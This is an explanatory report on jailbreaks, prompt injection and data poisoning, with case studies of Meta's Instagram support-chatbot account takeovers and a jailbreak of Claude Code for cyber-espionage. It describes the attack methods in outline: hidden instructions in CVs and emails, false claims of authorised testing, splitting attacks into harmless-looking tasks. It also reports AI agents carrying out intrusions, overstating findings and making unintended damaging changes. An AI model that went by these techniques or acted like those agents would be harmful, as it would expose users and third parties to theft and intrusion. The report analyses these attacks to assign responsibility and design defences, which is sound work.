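# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning: attacker's misuse, developer's failure, or both

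## What the three attacks are, and why responsibility for them is disputed

Jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks on artificial intelligence systems, especially those that run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Each attack works through material that the model reads or learns from, so the attacker may not need a stolen password or access to the developer's computers.

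Harm from such an attack has at least two causes: a person who set out to cause it, and a weakness in the system that let the person succeed. Some people call these events misuse of AI, and others call them failures of AI. The choice of label often determines, without much argument, whether anybody reports the event, who repairs the product and who compensates the people harmed.

### The attacks

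In a jailbreak, a model's own user deliberately gets it to do something its developer trained or set it to refuse. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, and many also filter the model's inputs and outputs. The user words or arranges the request so that these safeguards do not stop it.

Prompt injection is an input that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The operator, usually called the deployer, is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, for example to serve customers. A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. In most products, the deployer or developer writes standing instructions, the user adds a request, and the software may add emails, web pages or search results.

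In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the system's standing instructions. For example, a shopper might get a shop's chatbot to grant a refund that the shop's rules don't allow. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read later, and need not use the system. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model complies, so the recruiter, who is the user, gets a worthless score.

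Jailbreaks and direct injection overlap. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classes both as attacks by the system's "primary user". People also mix up the names. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained in a blog post that they kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The confusion matters for responsibility because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but, as NIST points out, is in many cases the person harmed in indirect injection.

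Data poisoning means planting material in the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The attack can happen long before anyone uses the model. Its effect may be broad, such as generally worse answers, or so narrow that ordinary testing misses it. With a backdoor, for example, the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears. Developers of large models collect text from the public internet, where almost anyone can publish.

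It has been unclear how easy poisoning is in practice. NIST, writing about older predictive systems such as spam filters, says it is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. In October 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, said poisoning may be easier than previously believed. The person who eventually types a question into a poisoned model takes no part in the attack and has no practical way of knowing it happened.

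| Attack | Who the attacker is | Whose authority the system exercises | Who is harmed | Who is able to repair the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's own, stretched past the developer's limits | Usually other people, sometimes the user | The model's developer; a deployer can add filters |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The deployer's | The deployer, and people whose data it holds | Whoever builds the system and sets its permissions, with help from the model's developer |
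| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who writes something the system reads | The user's or the deployer's | Often the user, or people whose data the user holds | Whoever builds the system and sets its permissions; the model's developer can make success less likely |
| Data poisoning | An outsider who plants or alters training data | That of whoever runs the finished model | Users of the model and people affected by its output | The developer, who chooses the data and can retrain |

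### Why a model takes orders from a document

Most software keeps commands and data apart, so it may seem odd that a program would follow instructions in a CV. David C explains the difference by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the website's database. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection by specifying in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database treats the rest as data, whatever it contains. SQL injection peaked around 2010. A decade of breaches then led to better habits, and the attack is now rare in websites.

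A language model has no equivalent division to enforce. It receives the deployer's rules, the user's question and the stranger's email as a single stream of tokens, or fragments of words, and all it does is predict the next token. Developers label the parts of the stream by origin and train models to give some labels more weight than others, but the labels are a weak barrier. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label. David C argues that because models have no built-in division, prompt injection may never have the complete cure that SQL injection has.

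Even if the model cannot be fixed, the developer of a product can limit the damage a successful injection does. David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security engineer's term for a program with special powers that is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. An assistant that can open a user's files and send mail in the user's name fits this description. The possible damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do, and ordinary software can restrict that without relying on the model's judgement. One simple rule is that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's files.

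Poisoning happens earlier, during training, but exploits a related difficulty. Training adjusts a model to fit whatever text it is given, and a hostile document may look much like any other. Developers can check that a downloaded dataset matches the version its publisher released, and can filter the data they collect, but NIST warns that poisoned items may be very hard to find in a very large collection. A developer who discovers poisoning after release may have to retrain the model.

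### Misuse, malfunction and the test for a mixed incident

A person misuses an AI system by using it for a harmful or forbidden purpose. An AI system malfunctions when it fails to behave as its developer intended or stated. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which many databases follow, covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. The European Union's AI Act also includes malfunctioning in its definition of a serious incident.

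Misuse and malfunction can each occur without the other. A fraudster who has a chatbot draft a polite business letter and sends it to victims misuses a system that works as its developer intended. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a real case of malfunction without misuse. With no attacker involved, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by acting on a computer) made unintended changes to a user's machine, after which the machine was unusable.

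The attacks in the table usually combine the two, and the technical vocabulary reflects this. NIST uses the term "integrity violation" when an attacker forces an AI system to misperform against its intended objectives, in a way that serves the attacker. The term covers both the attacker's action and the system's misperformance.

A mixed incident is one in which the harm would not have happened without both the attacker and the weakness in the system. One can test for this by asking whether the harm would still have occurred without the attacker, and then whether it would have occurred with the attacker but without the weakness.

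**Example – a customer's file sent to a stranger**

An insurance broker uses an AI assistant that can read staff email, open customer files and send messages. A software company built the assistant using another developer's model.

A stranger sends the broker an email that looks like an ordinary enquiry, but part of it tells the assistant to send a certain customer's file to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, it reads the email, sends the file, and then writes the summary.

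The incident is a mix of misuse and malfunction because the file would not have been sent without both the stranger and the assistant's weakness. Without the stranger, the employee would simply have received a summary. Without the weakness, the assistant would have reported an email containing a strange request and left the file where it was. The case would have been misuse alone if the employee had told the assistant to send the file to a buyer, since the assistant would have obeyed a person entitled to instruct it. If the assistant had attached the wrong file to a routine reply, that would have been malfunction alone.

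The test shows that a weakness mattered, but not whose weakness it was. In the example, the model treated a line in an email as an order, the software company let the assistant send files outside the firm without asking anyone, and the broker gave it access to every customer's records. Changing any one of these could have kept the file inside the firm.

"Weakness" also needs a limit, or the test will find one everywhere. If the chatbot couldn't write letters, it couldn't have written the fraudster's letter, but writing letters is what the chatbot is for. A weakness here means a point at which the system departs from what its developer intended or stated. One drawback of this definition is that a developer who states very little about how a product should behave leaves less that can be called a malfunction, which is one reason to also ask what users could reasonably expect.

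Someone whose jailbreak fails on one model can try another, so repairing a single model may move the harm elsewhere without preventing it. The test still works for the event that took place, with that model and that user, but it is a less reliable guide to how much harm a repair would prevent.

### Three answers

One answer is that the event is misuse because the attacker chose the harm. In its strongest form, this argument holds even if the developer was careless, because intending an injury is different from failing to prevent one. The stranger wanted the customer's file, which the software company wanted nobody to have. Treating the event as a product failure equates the two and can leave the offender out of the record altogether. The argument also has a practical version, based on how widespread the weakness is. By the time of its December 2025 trends report, AISI had found universal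 jailbreaks, meaning techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. If every product has the weakness, it can hardly be what makes a particular product defective.

The opposing answer, based on the same finding, is that the product failed under foreseeable conditions. A developer who knows that every tested system has given way to some kind of attack cannot call the next one a surprise. Prompt injection is similarly foreseeable. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, ranked it first in August 2026 for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP advises designing systems on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction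 boundary. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement, and prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams' efforts to stop it, but there would also be few incidents if the danger were smaller than practitioners believe. Either way, a developer who has read the list can foresee prompt injection, even if it is rare.

The best evidence for this second answer is a comparison between products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports the results of running the same attacks on four leading models. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every field tested cost $58, and one that worked only for cyberattacks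 cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost of finding one above $14,000. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers' products already had defences against, and FAR.AI concludes that security is now a matter of choice rather than a limit of the technology.

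The dollar figures depend on FAR.AI's own toolkit and are not market prices, and FAR.AI does not certify the two stronger models as secure. It also did not measure prompt injection by third parties, so the result does not apply to the broker's assistant. Within its scope, though, the result seriously weakens the argument that a weakness all developers share is no developer's failure, because one developer can still do much worse than its competitors even if no developer can reach perfect security.

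According to the third answer, the attacker and the weakness are both causes, and a record should list them separately. Ezell and colleagues apply this to an injection that makes an agent send a user's private information to a third party. They list poor screening of inputs as a factor in the system and the malicious web page as a factor in its surroundings. Better screening would address the first and blocking known malicious sites would address the second, and these remedies often fall to different parties. They also list the agent's misreading of the situation, which is the most immediate cause of the harm but results from the other two factors.

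A reporting form can follow the same logic. In *Position*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) propose one for AI security incidents, with separate entries for the attacker's intent, the root cause, the security measures already in place and the resulting harm. A single report can therefore record both what the attacker intended and what made the attack possible. The form leaves out the use of AI to attack other targets, which they regard as a separate matter. If a criminal jailbreaks a model and then uses it against a company, the form would cover the jailbreak but not the attack on the company.

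Two objections to recording both causes have some weight. The first is that it takes more work (the proposed form has over 25 questions) and requires information that outsiders rarely have. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases usually lack the internal records that would show how an injection succeeded. The second is that a list of causes can become a way of blaming nobody in particular, which is a fair complaint if the list is supposed to settle liability. As a description of what happened, though, the third answer is the most accurate of the three because it includes both of the causes that were necessary for the harm.

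### Four questions behind one label

Part of the dispute persists because the terms "misuse" and "malfunction" are used to answer several questions at once: who caused the harm, who must report it, who must repair the weakness, and who pays. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes classifying incidents from defining them in law. Reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and a database can use several classifications because they describe different aspects of it. Legal definitions leave less room for such differences because they determine what somebody is obliged to do.

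The broker's case had two causes, the stranger and the weakness in the assistant. Whether an incident must be reported depends on the wording of the particular law, and often more on the kind and severity of the harm than on its cause. For instance, California's law on the most advanced models makes four kinds of event reportable, and a single leaked file is not one of them, whether the stranger or the software is to blame.

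Repairs have to come from whoever controls the system. The stranger may deserve all the blame, but only the software company or the broker can change the assistant's permissions. The label "misuse" does the most damage in practice here, because a developer who applies it and bans the offender's account, if there is one, may leave the same opening for the next person. The label "malfunction" has its own drawback, because it can lead a company to change the software without ever passing on what it knows about the attacker.

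The stranger may be abroad, penniless or impossible to identify, and the customer's only realistic claim for compensation may then be against the broker or the software company. Whether it succeeds will depend on what each of them promised, what the contract between them says, and what precautions a court thinks each should have taken.

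## Instagram accounts taken over through Meta's AI support assistant, 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's customer support chatbot for access. Meta owns Instagram and both built and ran the chatbot, so it controlled the whole system, whereas the imaginary insurance broker shared responsibility with a software company and a model developer. People disagree about which part of Meta's system failed and whether the AI had much to do with it.

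### Account recovery by chatbot

Meta announced the assistant in December 2025 and promised that it would make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that in March 2026 the company said it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the assistant could reset passwords. Account recovery was a real problem, since people locked out of Instagram could spend weeks going back and forth with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about cybercrime.

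Account recovery is difficult to secure because the person asking for help has usually lost their password, the normal proof of identity. Services therefore tend to rely on information they already have, such as the email address on file. They send a link or code to that address, and only someone who can open the inbox can continue. This check fails if the person asking can supply a new address, because receiving a code there doesn't show that they own the account.

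Attackers posted videos on Telegram in which someone asks Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address to another person's account. The assistant sends a code to the new address, and whoever receives it can set a new password and lock the owner out. The attackers also disguised their location to appear near the owner. Meta had said in December that its systems were getting better at recognising familiar devices and locations, and the disguise seems to have satisfied that check. Location is weak evidence of ownership because everyone else in the owner's town shares it.

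### How the takeovers spread, and when they stopped

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), a public list of filings by companies, gives 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it, 44 days later. Engadget, citing 404 Media, says that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March.

Videos of the method spread through several Telegram channels on the last weekend of May, and hackers began taking over well-known accounts. Reported victims include the cosmetics retailer Sephora, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force John Bentivegna, and the Obama White House, whose account had been dormant since 2017. Pro-Iranian images appeared on the last two accounts. The Obama hack may be a separate incident, since Meta agrees that it happened but disputes that the hackers used the assistant, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked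 Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* reports that many of the other victims had usernames that were a single letter or a common word. Collectors pay for such names. The hackers behind one of the videos claimed that the names they had seized could be resold for more than half a million dollars in total.

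On Monday 1 June, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, wrote that the issue had been resolved. Meta repeated this on Tuesday in a statement to Global News (*Meta says hackers can no longer access accounts through its AI chatbot*). The same day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels said the method still worked. Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher, reported losing a secondary account even though it had two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* also reports an unconfirmed claim from Telegram that Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat.

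These reports conflict with Meta's formal account, in which it disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links on the day it identified the attacks. Timing may explain some of the conflict, since an owner who rarely opens Instagram could discover a theft days after it happened. Meta was also sending password reset messages and asking some users security questions, which could look like an attack to users who weren't expecting them. Neither explanation accounts for Wong's report of a takeover despite two-factor authentication.

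### Meta's explanation

Stone declined to say how many accounts the attackers had taken. On Friday 5 June, Meta gave Maine's attorney general a figure of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. SecurityWeek correctly describes this as a maximum, though this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot* presents it as a minimum. Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password had been reset through the tool, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. The real owners may have made some of those resets.

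Meta gave its explanation of the cause in notices to state attorneys general. In the copy for Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta's associate general counsel Amber Hannah describes High Touch Support, an "AI-assisted account recovery system" that locked-out users can ask to email them a password reset link. Hannah writes that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blames "a bug in a separate code path". Because of the bug, the system did not check that the address a person gave was the one on the account, and it sent the link to unfamiliar addresses when it should have rejected them. The recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

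Hannah's letter uses the word "tool" in two senses. She first reports a vulnerability in "an Instagram account recovery support tool", then says a few lines later that the tool worked properly. Both statements can be true if the first refers to the whole recovery service and the second only to the chatbot. The service as a whole malfunctioned, because it sent strangers the means to enter other people's accounts, which Meta did not intend. This is true even if the chatbot did everything Meta had designed it to do.

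The faulty code may have been separate from the chatbot, but people evidently reached it through the chatbot. Meta says that disabling the assistant removed the vulnerable code path from production, the version of the software that the public uses.

Meta's explanation also differs slightly from the videos. Meta describes a reset link going to an address that did not belong to the account, while in the videos the attacker asks the assistant to link the new address to the account. If the linking happened first, a check that the reset address matches the one on the account might find nothing wrong. A complete fix would then have to require proof of ownership before an address is added as well as before a reset.

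Meta has a commercial reason to defend its AI, which it is building into much of its business, and only its own word supports its explanation. But the explanation is not especially flattering, because failing to compare two email addresses is an elementary mistake. Having admitted to it, Meta cannot blame an unsolved problem in AI research. The explanation also fits the simplicity of the attack.

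### Theft, persuasion or a missing check

The attackers were thieves who took other people's accounts, defaced some and offered others for sale. The trade in stolen usernames is older than the assistant. Sellers previously relied on methods such as tricking owners into revealing their passwords or bribing telephone company staff to transfer a victim's number. Banning and prosecuting offenders is a remedy for the theft, but punishing one seller does little to stop others who have watched the video.

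Meta also knew that thieves wanted these accounts. In a letter released by the National Association of Attorneys General (2024), state attorneys general told the company that account takeovers were unusually frequent and persistent on its platforms. According to *Class Action Complaint* (Isgur, 2024), a lawsuit against Meta over a stolen Facebook account, New York's attorney general received 73 complaints about takeovers in 2019 and 783 in 2023. Anyone designing a new way to recover accounts in 2025 therefore had good reason to expect that thieves would try to exploit it.

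A second reading is that the attackers talked the chatbot into doing something it should have refused. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) says Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but there are many others and nobody can block them as a class.

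The attackers, however, only made a plain request, and the assistant carried it out. Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection, and blames Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in a single conversation. Whether it was prompt injection depends on the assistant's standing instructions, which Meta's notice does not include. If Meta told the assistant to use only the address on file, the attackers got it to disobey its operator, which is direct prompt injection. If Meta allowed it to pass on any address and left the checking to other software, the assistant was following Meta's instructions. Meta said the tool functioned as intended, which suggests the second case.

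Schneier concludes that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough to decide who owns an account, which suggests that making the model harder to persuade would not be enough. If some wording will eventually persuade any model, Meta has to make that decision in a way that wording cannot affect.

This brings his position close to the third reading, that Meta left out an ordinary security check. If Instagram had used a web form that asked for a username and an email address, then sent a reset link to whatever address the visitor typed, thieves could have taken over accounts just as easily, and nobody would have called it an AI incident.

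The best evidence for the third reading comes from the accounts that had two-factor authentication. Engadget reported in a correction dated 10 June that attackers could request password resets for these accounts too, but could not take them over. The hackers who released the video said the same. The attackers and the assistant were the same whether or not an account had two-factor authentication, but the accounts that had it were protected by a check outside the model. Apart from Wong's report, the evidence indicates that this check was enough to stop the takeover.

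The assistant's behavior was still partly to blame, because the attacks would also have failed if it had refused to deal with unfamiliar addresses. But a few lines of code that compare two addresses are a more dependable safeguard than a model's refusal. The code gives the same result however the request is worded, whereas a model may refuse one request and then accept a reworded version.

It is harder to say whether the same attack would have worked on human staff. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have routinely verified the caller's identity, but Goldin's comparison is a reminder that human agents get fooled too. The chatbot's main effect was probably on the scale of the attack. Attackers took over 20,225 accounts in 44 days, an average of about 460 a day. A support desk receiving that many requests to redirect accounts to new addresses would have had many chances to notice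 a pattern. The lack of human staff also made things worse for the victims, some of whom told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person about their problem.

Meta's notice does not explain how the bug, a missing check, got into the product. Gergely Orosz, a technology analyst quoted by Computing, blames incentives at Instagram, where he thinks engineers had every reason to use AI and none to work on security. Meta had also carried out large layoffs shortly before the attacks became known. These are plausible reasons for the mistake to survive testing, but they remain an outsider's opinion.

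### The repair Meta made

Meta's repairs match the third reading. It switched off the assistant and cancelled the reset links, then put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint and told the owners to choose new passwords. It says it will fix its email address check before relaunching the tool, and that it is reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

On 5 June, therefore, Meta had still only promised to fix the bug. When Stone described the issue as resolved four days earlier, Meta had, by its own account, turned off the service that contained the bug. That was a sensible emergency measure, but it left the bug itself unfixed.

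Meta lists no changes to the model and no action against the attackers, though it may have taken other steps that it saw no need to describe to attorneys general. Even so, the list suggests that Meta did not think it needed a more resistant model before it could safely turn the assistant back on. Android Authority also reports that Meta attributes the problem to the verification systems around the model.

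An identity check in ordinary software also fits David C's rule about limiting a model's privileges. Someone who has not shown that an account is theirs has no rights over it, so an assistant acting on that person's word should have none either. Following this rule would have protected Instagram's users whether the attackers were persuading the chatbot or using a broken form, so Meta could choose a repair without settling the argument about labels.

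Meta also recommended that users turn on two-factor authentication. This is good advice, but it makes each owner responsible for guarding against an error in Meta's own system. The owners who lost accounts without this protection took no part in the conversations that led to the takeovers.

### Why Meta had to notify people

State breach-notification laws require a company to tell residents when someone gains unauthorised access to certain personal data it holds. Many states also require a notice to the attorney general. The laws differ on details such as which data count and how quickly the company must act, but the duty arises from the unauthorised access, regardless of what the intruder wanted or whether the software that let the intruder in used AI.

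Maine's public listing gives a good idea of what a state wants to know about a breach: the number of people affected, the dates of the breach and its discovery, the information acquired, and when and how the company notifies the victims. It has no entry for the attacker's motive or for the involvement of AI. In the entry for a description of the breach, Meta wrote only "Other".

The same duty applies under all three readings. Whether outsiders tricked a chatbot or exploited a flaw in ordinary code, they got into accounts that contained personal data.

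**Example – a reset link sent by mistake**

A user locked out of an account asks the support assistant for a reset link but mistypes the email address, entering a stranger's. The system sends the link to that address without checking that it matches the one on the account.

The stranger opens the link out of curiosity, sets a new password and reads the user's private messages.

The account's real owner made the request, and nobody planned an attack. The company still has to ask whether an unauthorised person gained access to personal data that the state's law covers.

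In its letter notifying Nebraska, Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed, but it listed what they could have seen, including dates of birth, contact details and direct messages. The letter cites no statute, so Meta's lawyers may have filed some of the notices as a precaution.

The filings gave the public the number that Stone had declined to disclose, a start date six weeks before the story broke, and a written explanation of the cause. They were less useful to the victims. The Maine Attorney General lists 19 June as the date Meta notified users, almost three weeks after the discovery, although Instagram had begun sending some of them security warnings in the first days of June. The listing also shows that Meta did not offer identity theft protection.

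### What an owner could recover

An older lawsuit in the federal court for northern California illustrates some of the difficulties an Instagram owner would face in seeking damages. In September 2024, Sara Isgur sued Meta on behalf of herself and others who had lost personal Facebook accounts to hackers and could not get back in. Hackers took her account in June 2023, and Meta failed to return it. She says they kept using it to try to defraud her friends and family. Her main argument is that Meta broke a contract, because it promises in its terms of service to "work hard" to maintain the security of its products.

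Judge William Orrick dismissed all the claims in January 2026 because the users had not identified a promise that Meta had broken, but he allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). They did, and by July a federal judge had indicated that the latest version would probably proceed, according to Yuan's *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward* (2026).

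Somebody who lost an account through the support assistant could make a more direct complaint than Isgur's. She objects mainly to what Meta failed to do after a hacker got in. In 2026, Meta's own system sent the hacker the link, and Meta has admitted in writing that it did so incorrectly. That mistake alone may not prove that Meta breached its contractual promise, however, because a company can work hard at security and still make a serious mistake.

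The amount at stake is also small. The terms Isgur quotes limit Meta's total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid Meta in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Most people pay nothing for Instagram, so if the same limit applied and all 20,225 people recovered $100, Meta would owe about $2 million. The owner of a username worth thousands of dollars would also receive $100, unless a court refused to enforce the limit or accepted a claim that did not depend on the contract.

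A regulator's penalty can be much larger. In December 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over the vulnerabilities behind a 2018 Facebook breach, even though outsiders had exploited those vulnerabilities too.

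## The jailbreak of Claude Code for cyber-espionage, 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that some of its users were breaking into other organisations' computers with Claude Code. Claude Code lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software, and programmers use it for everyday work. The case is a jailbreak because these users had to get the model past its training to refuse, whereas the Instagram thieves may simply have asked a chatbot for something it was set up to give.

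### What the group did

Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

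Human operators chose the targets and built software that assigned tasks to several copies of Claude at once. The model looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of this tactical work on its own, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. In one sequence, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving work that took the model one to four hours. The operators had to check the results because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

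To get past the model's refusals, the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and they divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless one at a time. But at the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, and the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also informed industry partners. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after discovering it, without naming any victims.

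### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Some security specialists thought the report confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking, while others thought it gave a misleading impression of what spies can currently do, according to the trade news site CyberScoop. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces an intruder leaves behind. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value".

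The most serious of these complaints is the lack of indicators. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, other organisations cannot tell whether the group attacked them too. Anthropic notified the victims it knew of, but it could only see what the group did with Claude. It found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' systems to other teams for longer-term use. Those teams could have carried on without Claude after the bans, and indicators would have helped defenders look for them.

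The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said the attack made thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error was large, and Anthropic uses the figure as evidence of the model's autonomy. The estimate of 80 to 90% also rests on Anthropic's analysis of its own records, so it is best read as a rough guide.

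The exact percentage matters little to the question of responsibility, because a model that did half the work would still have done things its developer had trained it to refuse. Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques matters more, because a well-funded state group could probably have attacked the same organisations without Claude, though more slowly or with more staff. If so, a stronger safeguard would have stopped this campaign but might not have protected those organisations from attack.

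### Why people usually call it misuse

Anthropic treats the case as misuse. The team that investigated it exists to look into misuse of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic titled its September 2026 report on dozens of further groups "Countering misuse of AI".

Calling the attack misuse fits the facts well. The attacker was Anthropic's customer, espionage was the purpose from the start, and the victims were strangers who may never have used Claude. The group had to lie to Claude to get its help, and when a forger fools a bank clerk, most people blame the forger first. The group also exploited flaws in the victims' own systems, which Anthropic had no power to repair.

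Banning the accounts is the natural remedy for misuse, but the next offender can tell the model the same lie from a new account.

### The case for also calling it a failure

Anthropic writes that it trains Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, and that the attackers tricked the model into bypassing its guardrails. On that description, the model malfunctioned. Besides banning the accounts, Anthropic also responded as a company would to a fault in its product. It improved its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen the main model's inputs and outputs, and started work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

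One could reply that Claude behaved reasonably given what it had been told. Security firms routinely break into their clients' systems with permission, and they follow many of the same steps as criminals. In a later guide to its safeguards, Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A model that sees only text cannot verify either of these.

This reply still leaves a failure, but places it outside the model. If the model cannot tell a tester from a spy, something outside it has to, much as Instagram needed ordinary code to compare two email addresses. Anthropic has since moved in this direction. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, it decided to block penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test a client's security) and similar work until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes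 a programme that gives verified security professionals more freedom than ordinary users.

The underlying weakness remains. Anthropic released its September model in two versions. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users, while Fable 5.1 is the same model behind stricter classifiers and is for the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic therefore relies on vetting and those classifiers to catch lies that the model may accept.

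### How long safeguards last

Whether to blame a developer for a jailbreak depends partly on how hard the jailbreak was to find. The AI Security Institute has measured this by recording how long skilled testers need to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the effort experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads AISI's team of testers, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, since capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies concludes that the gains come from the engineering effort developers put into safeguards, which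 supports FAR.AI's view that security is a matter of choice.

In spring 2026 AISI tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. The testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns, as Claude did in the espionage campaign. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

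Most criminals could not manage six hours of expert work, but anyone who obtains the resulting technique can reuse it until the developer blocks it. Attackers may not even need experts, because in February 2026 AISI described an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Developers more often report the share of attacks that succeed. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI collected a fixed set of hostile prompts that other AI models had written to jailbreak its earlier models. Half came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training. OpenAI then ran the prompts on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the classifiers and other outside safeguards switched off. These are the shares of attacks that got through, calculated from the refusal rates OpenAI published:

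| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 94.2% | 2.7% |
| Biology, severe | 89.7% | 1.8% |
| Violence, moderate | 78.4% | 5.3% |
| Violence, severe | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| Cyber | 41.0% | 8.5% |

The comparison favors Astra because the prompts were designed to beat older models. The figures also don't measure success rates against the finished product. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though 41% of the cyber prompts got through in OpenAI's test. The two results are compatible because OpenAI tested single prompts on a bare model, while FAR.AI looked for one technique that would work on most requests.

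Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated refusals may get the account flagged, which is why developers combine refusals with monitoring.

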